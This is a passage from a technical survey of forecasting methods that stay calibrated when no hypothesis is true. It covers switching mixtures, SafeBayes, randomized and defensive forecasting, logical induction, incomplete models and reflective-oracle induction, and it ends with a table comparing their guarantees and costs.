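The mixture works well on the doubling runs. With the hypotheses "99% heads" and "99% tails", it loses at most about 193 bits over the first 4,095 flips, while Laplace's rule loses about 3,770.

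If the hypotheses for a fair coin are that heads has probability 1/3 or 2/3, a switching rate of 1% still lets each weight reach 98%, so the forecast for heads can climb as high as 66%. At a rate of 50%, both weights return to one half after every flip, and the forecast is always 50%. A mixture over several switching rates would therefore come to forecast about 50%, provided it included the 50% rate. No switching rate would give the right forecast for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, because every average of 1/3 and 2/3 lies between them.

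Switching between hypotheses adds nothing essential to a search over all programs, because some of those programs already switch. In a small class of hypotheses, switching removes only the calibration errors that some sequence of switches would correct.

### Giving each observation less influence

SafeBayes, a method by the statistician Peter Grünwald, keeps the same class of hypotheses but changes how their weights are updated. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the new observation. SafeBayes first raises that probability to a power η between 0 and 1. If η is 1/2, an observation that is four times as likely under one hypothesis as under another only doubles the odds between them. Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and 0 leaves the weights fixed.

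Slower learning with a fixed η raises the limit on regret relative to a hypothesis with weight *w* from log₂(1/*w*) to (1/η) log₂(1/*w*). At η = 1/2, a limit of 100 bits becomes 200.

To choose η, SafeBayes tries several values and keeps the one with the lowest expected total log loss when each observation is forecast with a single hypothesis, newly drawn according to the current weights. In the regression experiments by Grünwald and van Ommen, the Bayesian mixture had a low log loss because its members made different predictions, though many of them predicted poorly on their own. Scoring the members separately exposes this problem and favours a smaller η. Grünwald's theorems show that if η is small enough and the class meets certain conditions, the weight concentrates around the nearest hypothesis.

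For the coin with hypotheses "1/3" and "2/3", the log-odds become η times the lead of heads over tails. With η = 0.01, a typical lead of 100 after 10,000 flips gives odds of only 2 to 1. But after 100 million flips the typical lead is 10,000, and the odds are again 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. With a fixed η, the swings take 1/η² times as long to reach a given size, but they still occur.

The swings die out if η shrinks fast enough. Suppose we use η = *n*^(−2/3) for the whole record after *n* flips. After a million flips of a fair coin, η is 1/10,000 and the typical lead is 1,000, so the log-odds are about 0.1 and the forecast is within one percentage point of 50%. If heads has probability 0.6, however, the lead is about 200,000 and the log-odds are about 20. The forecasts then settle at 67% instead of 60%, because a slower update can lead to the nearest hypothesis but cannot correct that hypothesis's probabilities.

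SafeBayes would not reliably choose a shrinking η for the fair coin. Both hypotheses have the same expected loss per flip, so one drawn at random also has that expected loss, whatever the weights are. Every η therefore has the same expected score, and which one SafeBayes chooses depends on chance.

### Announcing forecasts at random

A forecaster can also aim for calibration directly, without any hypotheses. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who may not randomize cannot guarantee calibration, as Oakes's theorem implies, but one who may randomize can bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on every sequence.

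The two results differ in what the opponent knows when choosing the next bit. Oakes's opponent reacts to the forecast, while Foster and Vohra's must choose without knowing the result of the forecaster's current random draw. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes the second setup as both sides moving simultaneously. For example, the forecaster might announce 30% or 60%, each with probability 1/2. An opponent who wants rain after low forecasts and sunshine after high ones must choose the weather without knowing which forecast will be announced.

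To see how randomizing helps, suppose all forecasts are multiples of 10%. So far, the steps forecast at 40% have produced 6 more 1s than expected, and those forecast at 50% have produced 3 fewer. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

We can measure the record by the sum of the squared errors, here 6² + 3² = 45. Apart from a term that is never more than 1, its expected change is

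- 2 × (1/3 × 6 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4 if the next bit is a 1
- 2 × (−1/3 × 6 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4 if the next bit is a 0

The opponent's choice makes no difference, and the change is small because the two forecasts are close together. If no level has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster can always find two neighbouring levels whose errors have opposite signs. Forecasts of 0% cannot have been followed by too few 1s, and forecasts of 100% cannot have been followed by too many, so the errors must change sign somewhere in between.

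Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, consider randomized methods that aim for calibration within a fixed tolerance. The error rate of these methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas prove that no faster rate is possible in general.

The guarantee also fails if people can react to a forecast before the outcome is fixed, as the builders do when they see a map of their road and then build it differently.

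### Forecasts that no smooth test can fault

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, avoid randomness by weakening the test instead. They represent a test by a gambler called Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. Each round has three steps:

1. Skeptic announces a continuous function *S*, where *S*(*p*) is the number of shares he will buy if the forecast is *p*. A share costs *p* dollars and pays $1 if the next bit is a 1. A negative number means that he sells.
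2. The forecaster looks at *S* and chooses *p*.
3. The next bit *y* appears, and Skeptic's capital changes by *S*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*).

The forecaster can ensure that Skeptic's capital never rises. If *S*(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, the forecaster chooses that *p*, and Skeptic does not bet. If *S* is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 100%, so Skeptic pays $1 for shares that can never be worth more. If *S* is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0%, so Skeptic gives his shares away. There are no other cases, because *S* is continuous and cannot change sign without passing through zero. The proof still works if an opponent sees the forecast before choosing the bit.

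We obtain calibration by giving Skeptic a strategy that would make him rich if the forecasts were miscalibrated. He divides his capital equally among 200 accounts, two for each of 100 narrow, overlapping ranges of forecasts. When a forecast falls in a range, he bets 1% of one account's capital that the outcome will be 1, and 1% of the other's against it. The bets shrink to zero towards the edges of the range, which keeps *S* continuous.

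If 1s came too often in some range, one of its accounts would grow exponentially. But the total capital never rises, so no account can grow more than 200-fold. By Vovk and colleagues' argument, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency in any range is then at most

ln 200 / (0.01 × *W*) + 0.01,

where *W* is the number of forecasts in the range, with those near the edges counting only partly. After 53,000 such forecasts, the gap is at most two percentage points.

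Defensive forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, as measured by tests that vary continuously with the forecast. This holds even against an opponent who produces a 1 exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecasts then approach 50%, and no continuous test can separate those just below 50% from those just above.

Vovk and colleagues also tested a simplified method called K29. It searches for a forecast at which the errors of similar past forecasts cancel out, giving more weight to closer forecasts. On 1,000 simulated fair coin tosses, K29's forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule. The next 1,000 bits were all zeros, and K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again during the 1,000 ones that followed, but lingered around 50%.

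Both varieties of defensive forecasting have a longer history. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing the continuous one.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) turns blurred calibration into sharp calibration by randomly rounding each defensive forecast to a neighbouring point on a grid. On a grid of 5% steps, for example, 87.5% becomes 85% or 90% with equal probability. For a million forecasts and a grid of 1% steps, the paper's bound guarantees with 99% probability that the total error at each grid point is at most about 26,000. For a level announced 100,000 times, that permits a gap of 26 percentage points between the forecast and the observed frequency, so the guarantee becomes useful only after many more forecasts.

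### Why calibration alone is cheap

None of these methods needs the past to resemble the future. Perdomo and Recht show this with a weak requirement, that the average forecast match the overall frequency of 1s. One defensive strategy that meets it is to forecast 0 first, then always forecast with certainty that the next bit will equal the previous one. After *T* steps, the average forecast differs from the frequency by at most 1/*T*, whatever the data. But on the sequence 101010…, every forecast is wrong and the log loss is infinite.

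Checking each level of forecast separately rules out that strategy, but a forecaster who says 50% at every step of an alternating sequence still passes. Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that Foster and Vohra's theorem casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

If events forecast at 80% have happened less than 80% of the time, a forecaster can cheat by forecasting 80% for a few events that are certain to happen, which raises the rate toward 80%.

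Better tests use more information. Vovk and colleagues let Skeptic's bets depend on whatever the forecaster knows before each step, such as whether the step is odd or even. *Predictions as statements and decisions* warns that separate tests are not enough. Suppose that forecasts of 40% and 60% are equally common on odd and on even steps, with these frequencies of 1s:

| | Forecast 40% | Forecast 60% |
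|---|---|---|
| Even steps | 20% | 80% |
| Odd steps | 60% | 40% |

The forecasts are correct on average at each of the two levels, and on odd steps and on even steps, but they are wrong by 20 percentage points in each of the four combinations of level and odd or even step.

Defensive forecasting can also limit regret. Perdomo and Recht give a version whose total log loss exceeds that of the best of *N* experts by at most log₂ *N* bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 experts. The experts' predictions can depend on the forecast, as long as they vary continuously with it. For example, an expert could be a corrected copy of the forecaster that predicts 70% whenever the forecaster predicts about 80%. M's class may not include this kind of expert.

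However, the tests and experts must be chosen in advance, and the forecasts are informative only if at least one of those tests or experts is informative. For example, if the forecaster competes only with constant forecasts and these are poor, the guarantee does not ensure good forecasts.

### A market that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction applies a similar idea to an infinite list of opponents. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them.

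Their method assigns each mathematical sentence a price between $0 and $1, which serves as its probability. A share in the sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day a slow deductive process publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. A trader's strategy must vary continuously with the prices and be computable in time polynomial in the day number.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute one. Their program combines the traders, limits how much each may lose, and searches for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit.

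Traders' bets must vary continuously with prices, for the same reason as in defensive forecasting. A sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they could make money on this sentence at any price.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. Convergence rules out endless swings like those between "1/3" and "2/3", at least for the price of any one sentence.

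The calibration theorems are about sequences of sentences that a program can write down efficiently and that the axioms eventually prove or refute. The market prices the *n*-th sentence on day *n*:

- **Recurring calibration.** Suppose infinitely many prices fall between *a* and *b*, with blurred edges. If the share of true sentences among them converges, its limit is between *a* and *b*. If it does not converge, it still returns infinitely often to values arbitrarily close to that range.
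- **Recurring unbiasedness.** Take any selection rule that a program can calculate efficiently and continuously from the prices, and that selects infinitely many sentences. The average difference between price and truth comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. If it converges, it converges to zero.
- **Unbiasedness from feedback.** Suppose also that the selected sentences are far enough apart for a program to calculate efficiently whether each one is true before the market has to price the next. Then the average difference does converge to zero.

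Garrabrant and colleagues use an example to show why the feedback condition matters. It has groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each sentence in a group is the claim that the same very distant digit of π is even, so the whole group is either true or false. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is a sensible price for each sentence. But after a group of a billion true sentences, about 90% or more of all the sentences so far are true, and a later group of false ones can bring the share below 10%. The market's record looks very poor even though each forecast was reasonable when made.

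These theorems concern sentences that mathematical proof can settle, so they do not directly guarantee calibration on observations that no program generates. The algorithm is also impractical. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it uses resources inefficiently and that their convergence bounds are poor.

### The case for dropping strict Bayesian updating

Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* uses logical induction to argue that rational people need not always follow Bayes' rule. In the usual argument for the rule, a bookmaker knows in advance how someone will revise their probabilities after each observation. If the revisions depart from Bayes' rule, the bookmaker can offer a series of bets that guarantees the person a loss.

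Demski considers this assumption too strong, because a bookmaker may know someone's present beliefs without knowing their future ones. People also change their minds by thinking, without new observations, and Bayes' rule does not cover this. He would rather require that beliefs converge and be calibrated, which Bayes' rule does not ensure when every hypothesis is wrong.

Demski's conditions exclude endless oscillation and poor calibration. One objection is that giving up the Bayesian update rule gains little, because we can describe almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update on suitable imaginary evidence. But if the rule permits almost any change, it cannot by itself prevent these failures.

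Another reply is that a Bayesian can handle unreliable observations by treating the message received as certain and modelling the errors that may have affected it. Demski answers that the hypotheses must then describe the Bayesian's senses and memory as well as the world, which makes it even less likely that one of them is true.

Logical induction protects only against efficient traders, so it offers no defence against a bookmaker with a much larger computer. Such a bookmaker might predict how someone will revise their beliefs and use the prediction to exploit that person.

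The most serious practical objection is that Bayes' rule specifies exactly how to use the next observation, while convergence and calibration are only conditions that the resulting predictions should meet. Logical induction does provide a procedure, but it is too slow to use. Demski's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat Bayes' rule as the whole of rationality, but it doesn't yet give forecasters a general replacement.

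### Hypotheses that leave something open

An ordinary hypothesis must give a probability to every bit. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) instead uses convex sets of probability measures as hypotheses. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed this idea into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision in which an agent judges an action by its worst expected result over such a set.

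The earlier rule that every even bit repeats the bit before it corresponds to the set of all measures that obey it, whatever probabilities they give the odd bits. The hypothesis is true if the source's measure is in this set, even if no program can describe the odd bits or if an opponent chooses them after seeing the forecasts.

Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of such hypotheses, subject to a technical condition, there is a forecaster whose forecasts approach, with probability one, every true hypothesis in the collection, even if several are true at once. The forecasts can also cover more than the next bit, but one has to decide beforehand how much weight to give the distant future.

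The proof again uses gamblers. For the rule about even bits, one gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on a repeat whenever the forecast of a repeat is 80% or less. Each win multiplies his money by at least 1.25, so after 31 bets he has at least $1,000. The forecaster chooses probabilities at which all the gamblers together make no profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. Forecasts of 80% or less must therefore stop, and the same argument works for 90% or 99%.

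A hypothesis can also leave part of a single observation unspecified. One of Kosoy's examples is a rule that the next number is odd, with no restriction on which odd number it is. Another is a sensor that shows 0, 1 or 2 and gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring.

If a true hypothesis gives an exact probability on certain steps, the forecasts on those steps approach that probability and are calibrated. If it gives only a range, the forecasts need only approach the range. This theorem gives no guarantee for steps the hypothesis does not constrain. Kosoy proves with a fixed-point theorem that the forecaster exists, but does not analyse how much computation it would need.

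### A class that contains its own corrections

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) combines incomplete hypotheses with universal prediction. Its predictor is a mixture over all machines that can query a reflective oracle. These machines can compute the mixture's own forecasts, so the class includes corrected copies of the mixture, a kind of hypothesis that M's class may lack.

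Kusum analyzes the rule about even bits by comparing the mixture with a copy that forecasts each even bit with certainty and uses the mixture's own forecasts for the odd bits. Both make the same forecasts for the odd bits, so those bits add nothing to the regret. The mixture's total loss on the even bits is therefore at most the length of the rule plus a constant, however erratic the odd bits are. For M, we know only that the normalized forecasts of the even bits eventually become accurate.

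Kusum extends this to any rule that gives a computable lower and upper bound on the next probability. Let *d* be the distance from a forecast to the permitted range, and let K be the length of the shortest description of the bounds. If the source obeys the rule, then

2 × expected sum of *d*² ≤ (K + a constant) × ln 2.

This has the same form as the limit in Solomonoff's convergence theorem, with the distance to the range in place of the error.

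This answers a version of Garrabrant's second question. The forecasts of the fair tosses converge to 50% with probability one, whatever the adversary does between tosses. Kusum notes that her result does not settle the question for M.

The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, provided the edges of the range of forecasts being tested are blurred. Kusum proves this with a copy of the mixture that slightly raises its forecasts whenever they fall in that range. If 1s kept occurring there more often than forecast, the copy's lead over the mixture would grow without limit, which is impossible because of dominance. A copy that lowers the forecasts rules out the opposite error. If both copies have descriptions of 200 bits, including the constant, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of 1s is at most two percentage points once the range contains about 1.4 million forecasts.

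This is the kind of outside guarantee that Demski asked for, but it applies to a different predictor, which nobody can run because it needs a reflective oracle. The blurring is still necessary, for the same reason as with M.

### Guarantees and costs

| Method | Main guarantee | Calibration | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all hypothesis | Limited regret relative to the catch-all | Only if the catch-all can make the necessary correction | Someone must specify its forecasts |
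| Switching mixture | Limited regret relative to any schedule with few changes | Only if some schedule can make the necessary correction | Extra loss for each change and a little for each step |
| SafeBayes | Weight gathers near the nearest hypothesis, under conditions on the class and η | Only as good as that hypothesis | Slower learning |
| Randomized forecasting | Frequencies match forecasts on every sequence, with high probability | Sharp, at a fixed set of levels | The opponent must not see the random draw, and forecasts may be uninformative |
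| Defensive forecasting | No chosen continuous test makes money | With blurred edges, on every sequence | Someone must choose the tests, and forecasts may be uninformative |
| Logical induction | No efficient trader gains without limit at limited risk | Converges with enough feedback, otherwise may hold only from time to time | Far too slow to use |
| Sets of distributions (Kosoy) | Forecasts approach every true hypothesis in the collection | On steps where a true hypothesis fixes the probability | No practical algorithm and no stated rate |
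| Mixture with a reflective oracle (Kusum) | Limited regret relative to corrected copies of itself | With blurred edges, on every sequence | No program can compute it |
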